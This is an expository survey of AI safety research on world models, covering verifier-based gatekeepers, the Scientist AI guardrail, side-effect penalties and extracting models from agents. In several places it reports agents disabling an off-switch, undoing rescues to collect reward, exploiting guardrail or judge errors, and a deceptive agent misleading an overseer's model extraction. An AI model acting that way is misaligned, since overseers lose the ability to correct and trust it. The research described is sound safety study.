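The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach, but it has narrowed its plans. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 edition of the programme's thesis, one of its original aims in 2024 was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The programme now considers timely international agreement less likely. It has also moved £18 million from adapting AI models for the task to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The reason given in an interview published by ARIA (2025) was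 that many of the necessary AI capabilities would probably arrive soon without special funding.

The programme ends in 2027, and its first target is cybersecurity. Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour is much easier to describe formally than that of a building full of people. Success in cybersecurity would not show that a verifier could check the plans of a general-purpose agent.

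*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that learns a predictive model while building a symbolic version of it. A verifier could then reason about the symbolic version and measure how far it differs from the learned one. This would give the verifier access to more of what the agent has learned, but the check would no longer be fully independent of the agent.

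### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, leads a related project to train a predictor that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating, before the AI acted, the probability that the action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high.

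LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, bases its designs on the principle that understanding the world can be separated from preferring one outcome over another. This is a strong version of a goal-agnostic world model. It requires that the predictor's knowledge can serve many goals and that the predictor itself has no preference among outcomes.

In July 2026 LawZero released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the safety case depends on two features of the training. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". Second, training rewards the system for how well its theories explain data, and never for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance.

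Suppose a guardrail predicts that the delivery robot will break the vase, and the owner removes the vase in response. If training then scored the prediction against what happened, the guardrail would look wrong, and it could learn to prefer answers that make themselves come true. Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive.

According to the safety case, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if the stated assumptions hold. A predictor would have to give many coordinated dishonest answers to cause serious harm. Training doesn't reward this coordination, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that the coordination would require.

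This argument concerns hidden goals. LawZero says it does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes are a serious gap for a guardrail, because a planner that submits many plans may find the ones the guardrail misjudges. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

The distinction between claims ("a person watching would say that the vase is intact") and facts ("the vase is intact") also resembles the one between ELK's two reporters. Training text and human labels contain many examples of what people say, so the method has to make the predictor report facts even where people's statements are systematically wrong. If it works, a human could ask questions without first decoding an agent's latent state.

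Both Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI give up direct access to what the agent has learned. If the agent discovers a method of disabling a camera, and the separate model's theories don't cover that method, the separate model may approve the plan even though the agent's own model predicts that the camera will be disabled. Reading both models would catch more of these cases, as long as the two models don't make the same errors.

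### Consulting a separate model

Even with an accurate separate world model, an agent still has to use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine AI models that process images and text, including GPT-5 and versions of Llama and Qwen, on four kinds of interactive task, including Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, the models could try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so any bad decisions could not be due to an inaccurate simulation.

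Access to the copy usually didn't help. The average success rate rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, stayed the same for one model, and fell by four to eight points for the other six. The smallest Qwen model used the copy in about 7% of cases, while one of the Llama models used it in over 99%. When the models had to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

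The models often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without progress, and some misinterpreted the simulation results. Cases with more simulations tended to end in failure, but the simulations may not have caused the failures, because a model may use more of them when it is already having trouble with the task.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show what would happen. The simulations were imperfect, and having access to them barely changed the models' accuracy. The models mainly used the generator to confirm an answer they already had. If that answer was wrong, they could describe it to the generator, get a plausible video of it, and become more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing each with the evidence.

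These models were trying to complete tasks, not oversee another AI, and newer models may use simulations better. But an AI overseer could make the same mistake by simulating only the proposed plan and looking for signs that it works. In the delivery robot example, the overseer should also simulate taking the long route and leaving the parcel at the depot, and check whether the vase breaks in each case. If only the short route breaks the vase, the comparison will show this as long as the model predicts the difference correctly.

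## Measuring side effects with a learned model

An overseer who compares imagined outcomes still has to know what to look for, and may not think to check whether a robot's plan breaks a vase. Side-effect measures are meant to avoid this problem by penalising change in general, so that designers don't have to list every kind of damage in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such a measure as a combination of choices. Designers choose a baseline state s′ to compare the current state s with, a number d(s; s′) that says how much has changed, and a weight β. At each step the agent receives

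task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Weighting the penalty lets the agent take an irreversible action when the reward is large enough, whereas a strict rule would forbid all such actions. Breaking a vase on the shortest path saves only a little time, so a moderate penalty outweighs the gain. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the same penalty.

### Baselines and lists of changes

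The starting state is the simplest baseline, but a penalty measured from it also includes changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With a starting-state baseline and the reachability measure described below, it took the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it.

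The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to take the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a change from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting.

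A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It penalises each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase hasn't broken yet, and by the time it falls, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase. To catch this damage, the agent has to simulate what would happen later if it acted and if it didn't, and compare the results.

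Both inaction baselines require predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment for this, but an agent with a learned model has to rely on its own predictions.

Designers also have to define what counts as change. They can list the components whose changes count, as *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does for software agents. In that paper, an action has a side effect if it changes a designated external component, such as a database or a financial ledger, in a way that doing nothing would not, and if the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. A list makes clear what the model must predict, but it protects the vase only if the designers included it. The more general measures are based on what the agent could still do after acting.

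### Relative reachability

Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to get to x. If γ = 1, this is just the highest probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

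The sum covers all |S| states, and the maximum means that gains do not cancel losses.

Relative reachability averages over states, so its penalty depends on the amount of damage. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so after one irreversible action, further damage adds no penalty. In one test, a box blocked the agent's path. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Either way, the agent could not return exactly to the starting state. Agents with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability almost always took the longer path.

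To apply the formula to the delivery robot, we give the vase its own square. The short route now runs from the depot through the vase's square to the office, and the long route runs through three other squares. The routes still take two and four moves, so they are still worth 0.9 and 0.729. The robot has six possible positions. The vase can be intact or broken when the robot is in five of them, but it is always broken when the robot is on the vase's square, so there are 11 states.

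Suppose the robot can move in both directions between neighbouring squares and γ = 1 in the reachability formula. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 11 states. Delivery ends the task on both routes, so we compare them one step before it. On the short route, the robot is then on the vase's square and can reach only the six states with a broken vase. It has lost access to five states, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. On the long route, it can still reach all 11 states, so the penalty is 0.

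With the penalty, the short route is worth 0.9 − 5β/11. This is less than 0.729 if

β > 0.171 × 11/5 ≈ 0.38

so any weight above about 0.38 makes the robot choose the long route. If the long route is closed, the robot still delivers the parcel as long as β is below 0.9 × 11/5 = 1.98. With a weight between these values, it breaks the vase only when there is no other way to deliver.

A model that omits the vase has only six states, and the robot can reach all of them on either route. Both penalties are therefore zero, and no penalty weight changes the robot's choice of route. A model that includes the vase but predicts that it never breaks gives the same result. An objective-shaped model can have either fault.

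Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation. The exact version compares all pairs of states, and the earlier building with 20 breakable objects has about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states. That set would need to include some states with an intact vase.

### Future tasks

A later paper derives a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete possible future tasks:

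β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, each future task is to reach a goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

This reward alone would again encourage the agent to take the sushi, since a future task might need it. The researchers therefore add an imaginary second agent, which starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both have completed it. If there are no chance events, the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, then the task contributes

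min( γⁿ, γⁿ′ )

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the task would take two steps by default, so it is worth 0.81. If the agent's actions lengthen it to four steps, the value falls to 0.656. If they shorten it to one, the value stays at 0.81. The agent loses credit for making future tasks harder but gains none for making them easier. The loss equals the corresponding term in relative reachability, so the two measures create the same incentives when there are no chance events.

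The experiments compared exact calculations with a neural network that estimated the value of reaching any goal state from any starting state. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode, except in the first column, which shows the average number of interferences with the sushi. Both future-task versions include the imaginary second agent.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
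|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without the imaginary agent, the exact version interfered with the sushi every time. The learned version prevented most of the damage and could handle the largest puzzle, but it was less reliable than the exact one even in these tiny worlds. The network received the state directly, so its errors came from learning the values and not from a latent state that omitted the vase.

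### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces the reachability of states with the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for an action a in state s as

Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then pursuing auxiliary goal i as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, then multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its task reward.

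The auxiliary goals need not include the goal the designers care about. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal often correlates with the ability to achieve others, so preserving the agent's ability to achieve random goals may also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. In their experiments, each auxiliary goal gave every state an independent random reward. They normally used 30 goals, but five were enough to stop the agent pushing a box into a corner.

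One auxiliary goal for the delivery robot could give a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with the vase intact. If the robot waits for one step, it can still get there in four more, which is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Starting along the short route breaks the vase and reduces the value to 0, for a penalty of 0.656 before scaling. Starting along the long route increases the value to 0.9³ = 0.729, for a penalty of 0.073. An auxiliary goal of arriving at the office regardless of the vase gives nearly equal penalties for the short and long routes, 0.09 and 0.081, so it does little to protect the vase.

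Relative reachability needs the states themselves, because it counts how many the agent can no longer reach. A value-equivalent model is enough for attainable utility preservation, which needs only correct Q-values, if the model's training covered the auxiliary goals and the policies that pursue them. This holds even if the model gets many other things wrong. By the span criterion, the model is also enough if the functions used in planning for those goals lie in the span of the ones it was trained on.

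Adding auxiliary goals to training can also force a model to represent more of the world. In the earlier ten-state version of the robot's building, a model could predict the right values for every goal about position, whatever it assigned to the 40 probabilities that the vase is broken after a move. Suppose training adds the goal of reaching the depot with the vase intact, and the robot can always get there without breaking it. This goal has a positive value in every state with an intact vase and zero value in every state with a broken one. If the reward for this goal is correct, the model predicts the right average value after a move only if it also predicts the right chance of breakage, so this one goal determines all 40 probabilities. The networks in Vakalis's experiments learned one variable for each independent prediction they had to make, which suggests that training could have a similar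 effect in practice.

Comparing an action with only one step of inaction can understate the penalty for delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the paper's γ of 0.996. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. To get the full penalty of 250, the agent has to simulate continued inaction until the shutdown. A value-equivalent model can support this only if it also gives the right values for waiting several steps before pursuing each auxiliary goal.

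### Random goals and the latent state

Giving every state its own random reward works in a grid world with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states. The agent earns rewards for building or removing patterns of cells and causes side effects by disturbing green cells that don't affect its task reward.

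The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting images to train an encoder that compressed each image into a single number, which became the reward for one auxiliary goal. They then trained a network for a million steps to estimate the goal's Q-values, and finally trained the agent on its task with the penalty. For comparison, they built a second auxiliary goal without an encoder, by giving each pixel of a shrunken image a random weight and adding up the weighted values. The table compares side effects with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

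| Task | Goal from the encoder | Goal from random pixel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Slight reduction |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Slightly worse than the encoder |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |

In the third task, the agent with the encoder also earned 11% more reward than the one without a penalty. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state usually stopped the agent from earning any reward there, because the random cells kept changing the scene.

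A single number worked surprisingly well, given that it must leave out almost everything in the image. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. In their sweep of settings, more auxiliary goals or a larger latent state often made results worse. They attribute the effect of the larger latent state to the Q-values being harder to learn.

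This explanation may not extend to the robot's vase, which has no effect on anything else. Suppose an encoder gives the same latent state whether the vase is intact or broken. Any reward calculated from the latent state is then the same too. If the vase also has no effect on later latent states, the Q-values are the same, and breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty. Drawing a thousand random goals instead of one doesn't help, because all their rewards are calculated from the latent state. If breaking the vase does affect something the encoder represents, for example by leaving fragments that block the robot's way, the penalty can detect that effect.

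Auxiliary goals calculated from raw observations can avoid this blind spot. If the reward gives each pixel a random weight, breaking a visible vase changes some pixels and so almost certainly changes the reward. But as with models trained on images, a small vase has little effect, and a vase out of view has no effect. Turner and colleagues also shrank the image for both kinds of goal, which can remove details. Their results suggest that goals based on raw observations are harder to learn, although they avoid the encoder's omissions.

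### Recent work with learned models and scores

More recent methods apply similar penalties to agents that imagine the consequences of their actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) estimates Q-values in imagined situations, compares each action with doing nothing, and penalises only negative effects. Like the earlier measures, it cannot penalise an effect that those Q-values don't reflect.

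An agent can also learn which changes are reversible from the order of its observations. If recordings often show an intact vase followed by a broken one but never the reverse, breaking it is probably irreversible. The agent doesn't need a full model of the world to learn this, but its observations must show the vase and its predictor must keep that information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions this approach, which dates from 2021, in connection with AI agents that use software tools.

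Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the Q-values with any numerical scores, such as ratings from smaller AI models. They also adjust the weight while the agent is working:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss observed after an action, α is the acceptable average loss, and η scales each adjustment. Suppose a violation counts as a loss of 1, α is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Each violation then raises the weight by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so the weight stays level if one action in 20 is a violation. In tests on code editing and text-based games, violation rates came close to the targets.

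This removes the need to guess the right weight, but someone has to notice the violations. If nobody reports a broken vase, the method counts the action as safe and lowers the weight. The guarantee also allows some violations, which may be acceptable for cheap vases but not for irreplaceable ones.

A language model can also write a world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of situations into formal models with explicit states and actions. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 results passed a check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. Extra states and transitions were among the most common problems. One language model added bids that the rules of an auction-like game excluded, and its version grew to 101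 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models tended to omit structure instead, reproducing only 21% to 38% of the structure the researchers expected.

Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how these errors affect side-effect penalties, but the delivery robot example shows how they could. Suppose a generated model represents the vase correctly but adds 89 irrelevant states that the robot can reach by either route. The short route still makes five states unreachable, but the penalty falls from 5/11 to 5/100. The weight needed to protect the vase rises from about 0.38 to 3.42, so a weight of 0.5, which was enough with the original model, would no longer protect it.

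Even a model with the right states can predict them badly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven AI models in which overall accuracy could look good while the models missed many risky cases. Predictions also often got worse further into the future, and predicting delayed side effects requires looking that far ahead.

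### Problems a perfect model would not solve

A better world model doesn't guarantee that an agent using these measures will behave well. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a planner with a perfect model and the original form of relative reachability failed two of five tests by disabling its off-switch and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The planner with attainable utility preservation passed all five, but those tests cover only a few of the ways a measure can go wrong.

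No baseline works well in every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives an example in which an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise baseline penalises opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start. But that baseline led agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo an earlier effect of the agent's actions, and a baseline contains no information about which of them people want.

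Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. A stepwise baseline would compare the agent's actions with that crash, so it would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. A better default would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to define such a default for every kind of task.

An agent penalised only for losing abilities has no reason to accept being switched off, because preventing a shutdown preserves them. Turner and colleagues also penalise gains in ability, which discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. However, the agent may then also avoid useful changes that make other goals easier to achieve.

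The measures also use the agent's own options as a proxy for what people value. Relative reachability weights all states equally, although an owner may care much more about one vase than about the position of a hundred chairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights for different states from human feedback. Even then, a robot could lock the vase in a cupboard and keep the key. The robot could still reach every state it could reach before, but its owner could not.

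## Training a model that serves goals it was not trained on

No side-effect measure, probe or new goal can account for a vase that the agent's model leaves out. Before training the agent, a developer can try to prevent this omission in four main ways, which can be combined.

| Option | What the developer has to supply | What the model may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict or reconstruct observations | Varied recordings | Details that barely affect the prediction error |
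| Train on many goals | Many different rewards or instructions | Anything that none of the goals depends on |
| Add prediction targets | Labels for each variable that overseers need | Variables that nobody thought to list |
| Build the model apart from any agent | A separate dataset and training process | Anything missing from the dataset |

### Predicting observations

Self-supervised learning is the dominant way to train modern world models, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It helps with alignment because nobody has to anticipate which goals the model will later serve. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that a logo may not affect whether a cup will spill but may be essential for identifying a chemical reagent. If a laboratory trained a robot's model only to avoid spills, the model could discard the logos, and the laboratory couldn't later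 use it to fetch the right bottle.

The disadvantage is that the model also keeps a lot that no goal will need. Fu, Feng and colleagues argue in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) that features from large pretrained vision models contain so much irrelevant detail that they work poorly for planning and control. Their method compresses these features into a smaller latent state that keeps what the tasks require. They report that, using recordings without rewards, it predicts better and controls more precisely than earlier methods. But compression brings back a milder form of the original problem, because the latent state may omit a vase that is irrelevant to those tasks.

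Another way to save capacity is to predict latent states instead of rebuilding images. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares the two approaches in video models. After 200,000 training updates, latent prediction produced videos closer to the real ones in all four test conditions, by two standard measures of image similarity. The advantage also held in situations unlike the training data. Both measures score the whole image, so a model could score well and still get a small vase wrong.

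Goal-free training can also aim for a latent state that suits planning in general. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) describes a model in which the latent distance between two states reflects their commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one to the other and back. In a corridor of three squares, the commute time is 8 steps between the ends and 4 between neighbours. The paper proves that training produces these distances exactly if the environment involves no chance and every change is reversible. If a robot breaks a vase, it can never return to the state with the intact vase, so the commute time is infinite and the proof does not apply.

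Leaving out the goal often lowers performance at a known task, which is why Plan2Explore scored lower on average than Dreamer. But including the goal can also hurt performance. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) studies robots that infer a reward from demonstrations while they learn. When errors in reward and value also trained the encoder, the latent state collapsed in four of five training runs, and the robot's total successes fell by more than half. The inferred reward kept changing during training, which may have made collapse more likely than a fixed reward would. The goal-free version also had a limitation, since its predictions responded only modestly to the robot's actions.

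The case for goal-free models is stronger when the later task is unknown. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compares several ways of learning from recordings that contain no rewards. Planning with a learned latent model worked best in new variations of the environment and tolerated poor-quality data. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a user supplies the goal as an image after training.

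Prediction errors build up along a plan made with such a model. Suppose a route has ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and the model predicts 98%. The model's predicted success rate for the whole route is then 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, when the real rate is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A value function reduces this problem because it estimates the result of the remaining steps all at once, but engineers have to retrain it for each new goal.

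### The theorem about agents with many goals

A developer can train with rewards and still get a broad model by using many different goals. The main theoretical support for this is *General agents contain world models*, in which Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent's choices determine an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules, at least two actions and no hidden variables. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

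For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The procedure for extracting the model uses either-or goals. Suppose an overseer wants to know how likely the delivery robot is to open a stiff door when it pushes, and the true probability is 0.7. The overseer offers the robot a choice of two goals:

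- Push the door ten times and open it at most r times.
- Push the door ten times and open it more than r times.

The robot has to show by its first action which goal it is pursuing. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses it. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The overseer can read this estimate from the robot's policy before the robot pushes anything.

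The switch is less informative when the agent is imperfect. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse goal whenever that goal's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. This allows a mistake at r = 6 or r = 7 but not at r = 5 or r = 8. The switch could therefore come anywhere from r = 6 to r = 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

With more attempts, the error bound given earlier shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For an event of probability one half and a perfect agent, it falls from 0.1 at depth 51 to 0.05 at depth 201. If δ rises to 0.75, the error at depth 201 returns to 0.1. An agent can therefore fail at most of its goals and its choices can still contain an accurate model, if it can pursue long enough sequences.

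Richens and colleagues prove that, by contrast, we can't infer the size of any probability from the choices of an agent that aims only at the next step, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If one move breaks the vase 90% of the time and another 10%, the agent makes the same choice as it would if the figures were 51% and 49%.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to extract an accurate model, although the environment was tiny.

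A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, needs fewer goals because it offers the agent simpler choices, such as between one success and a run of failures. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.2. A perfect agent prefers one success (0.2) to eight failures in a row (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), but prefers seven failures in a row (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21) to one success. Those two choices alone narrow the probability to between about 0.188 and 0.204. With goals like these, the error falls roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

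### What can escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot's vase if nobody can repair it. Once the vase breaks, the robot can't return to any state with an intact vase, but the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. The extraction procedure fails too, because its queries involve repeated attempts from a starting state that the robot can't return to. It would work if somebody replaced the vase each time it broke. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible damage, which matters especially for safety.

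A variable can also fall outside the theorem's guarantee because no goal depends on it. The theorem's goals refer to complete states, so some of them distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. Suppose the robot is competent only at goals about its position. We can still apply the theorem by treating position as the whole state, but it then guarantees only a model of how the robot moves, not of what happens to the vase.

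Goals about observations leave a similar gap. The theorem still holds for an agent that sees only part of its environment, provided its goals refer to the environment's true state. If they refer to what its sensors detect, the agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying state. For example, a robot whose goal is for its camera images to show an intact vase needs no information about a vase behind the camera.

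The theorem also does not give engineers a component they can extract and read. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. That theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

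The extraction procedure avoids this difficulty by asking the agent questions, but the overseer has to name the states, and can ask about the vase only if the goals given to the agent can refer to it. Extracting everything is also impractical, because a robot with four actions in the earlier building with 20 breakable objects would have more than four trillion probabilities to estimate. An overseer checking one plan could instead ask only about the events that matter for it.

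Richens and colleagues suggest that extraction could support safety methods that need a model of the world, because the extracted model improves as the agent becomes more capable. This works only if the agent pursues the goals the overseer gives it. A deceptive agent could choose as if the short route were safe for the vase, and the overseer would then extract a false model.

Even a perfect extracted model lacks some useful knowledge. Suppose the vase falls and an alarm sounds in the same time step. To pursue any goal in that building, the robot needs to know only how likely its actions are to produce each combination of vase and alarm states. It doesn't need to know whether the falling vase sets off the alarm, but that becomes important if the owner changes the wiring. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals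 in a familiar one.

### Few goals and many goals

The theorem is compatible with value equivalence, which allows a model to be wrong about almost everything. Both require a model to be accurate about whatever the agent's goals depend on. At one extreme, the theorem's goals cover every state and every outcome, so the model can get little wrong. At the other, the value-equivalence examples have a few goals that depend on a few features, and the model can be wrong about the rest.

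The lower end of this range can be measured. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much you learn about an environment when you are told which policy is best for a single reward. They assume that the policy always takes the same action in the same state, and that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. For an environment with n states and m actions, the answer is exactly

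n log₂ m bits

for any reward that isn't the same everywhere. The reason is that there are mⁿ possible policies, and each is equally likely to be the best one. With 10 states and four actions, this comes to 20 bits. An unrestricted model of such an environment has 360 numbers that can vary independently, so the policy determines very little of it. The policies for five rewards can contain at most 100 bits between them.

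These figures concern only what the agent does in each state. The network that produces the actions and the agent's value estimates may contain more information about the environment. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models from the Q-values of agents in three versions of the Four Rooms grid. One goal was enough when moves were deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

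They also found that agents that performed better contained more accurate models. Among networks of different sizes that learned to control the simulated arm, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98. The agents all trained on the same four goals, so the result doesn't show that performance alone makes a model broader.

Their work suggests an easy way to enrich a single goal. In a finite environment without chance events, a developer could add a small random number to the reward for each state, so that a correct value function would almost always assign different values to an intact vase and a broken one.

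This method has two difficulties. First, the training process needs access to the true state, including the vase, to add the noise. Second, a network can easily miss small differences. If the noise makes two states differ by only 0.001, errors of 0.0005 in the agent's values can make recovery impossible. Larger noise would be easier to learn but would distort the task.

A developer who trains a model on many goals needs varied goals more than a large number of them. One goal that concerns the vase would teach the model more about the vase than a thousand goals that differ only in the delivery address.

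### Adding prediction targets

When overseers already know they care about the vase, the most direct method is to train the model to predict its condition. In Vakalis's experiments, this worked for a variable that self-supervised models had missed.

The developer has to specify exactly what the model should predict. *Physical AI* recommends stating the set of questions the predictions should answer, the acceptable error and how far ahead the predictions should reach. For the vase, the developer might require the model to predict the probability of breakage to within 0.01 for plans of up to 20 moves. Engineers could then test directly whether the model meets this requirement, including on moves that the robot rarely makes.

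The main difficulty is getting labels. A simulator can supply them automatically, but in a real building somebody has to check the vase. If the labels come from people who watch recordings, the model may learn to predict what those people would believe, which is the problem with ELK's human simulator. An extra target also leaves less of the model's capacity for the others.

The list of targets can never be complete. Tamassia and colleagues made it easy to write new goals over a few named variables, but not over anything else. Adding targets to a model that also predicts observations gives some protection against omissions, because the model may still learn an unlisted variable by predicting the observations.

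### World models without an agent

A goal can't distort a model that developers finish before they choose the goal. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) applies this idea to robots that follow written instructions. The researchers train a video world model on varied behaviour with no particular task and freeze it. They then train a robot policy on new tasks entirely inside the frozen model, using a separate vision-language model to classify each simulated attempt as a success or failure.

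Previous methods needed thousands of recordings of the new task to train the world model and the reward, but this one needs none. The world model stays frozen, so practice changes only the policy. However, the policy may learn to exploit errors in the world model or the judge, and neither will improve unless developers collect new data.

In his 2025 *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model that people can read, without building an agent. People would use the model to get the knowledge needed to make advanced AI safe, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks or a solution to alignment, without having to align a powerful agent first. They might also learn from it how to enhance human intelligence.

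The plan relies on compression. Suppose 1,000 images contain the same vase, which takes 10,000 bits to describe. Storing it separately for each image takes 10 million bits. Storing it once, plus 20 bits per image for its position, takes 30,000. Ruthenis argues that the shortest complete description of a large, varied dataset would store each shared fact only once, at every level from molecules to economies.

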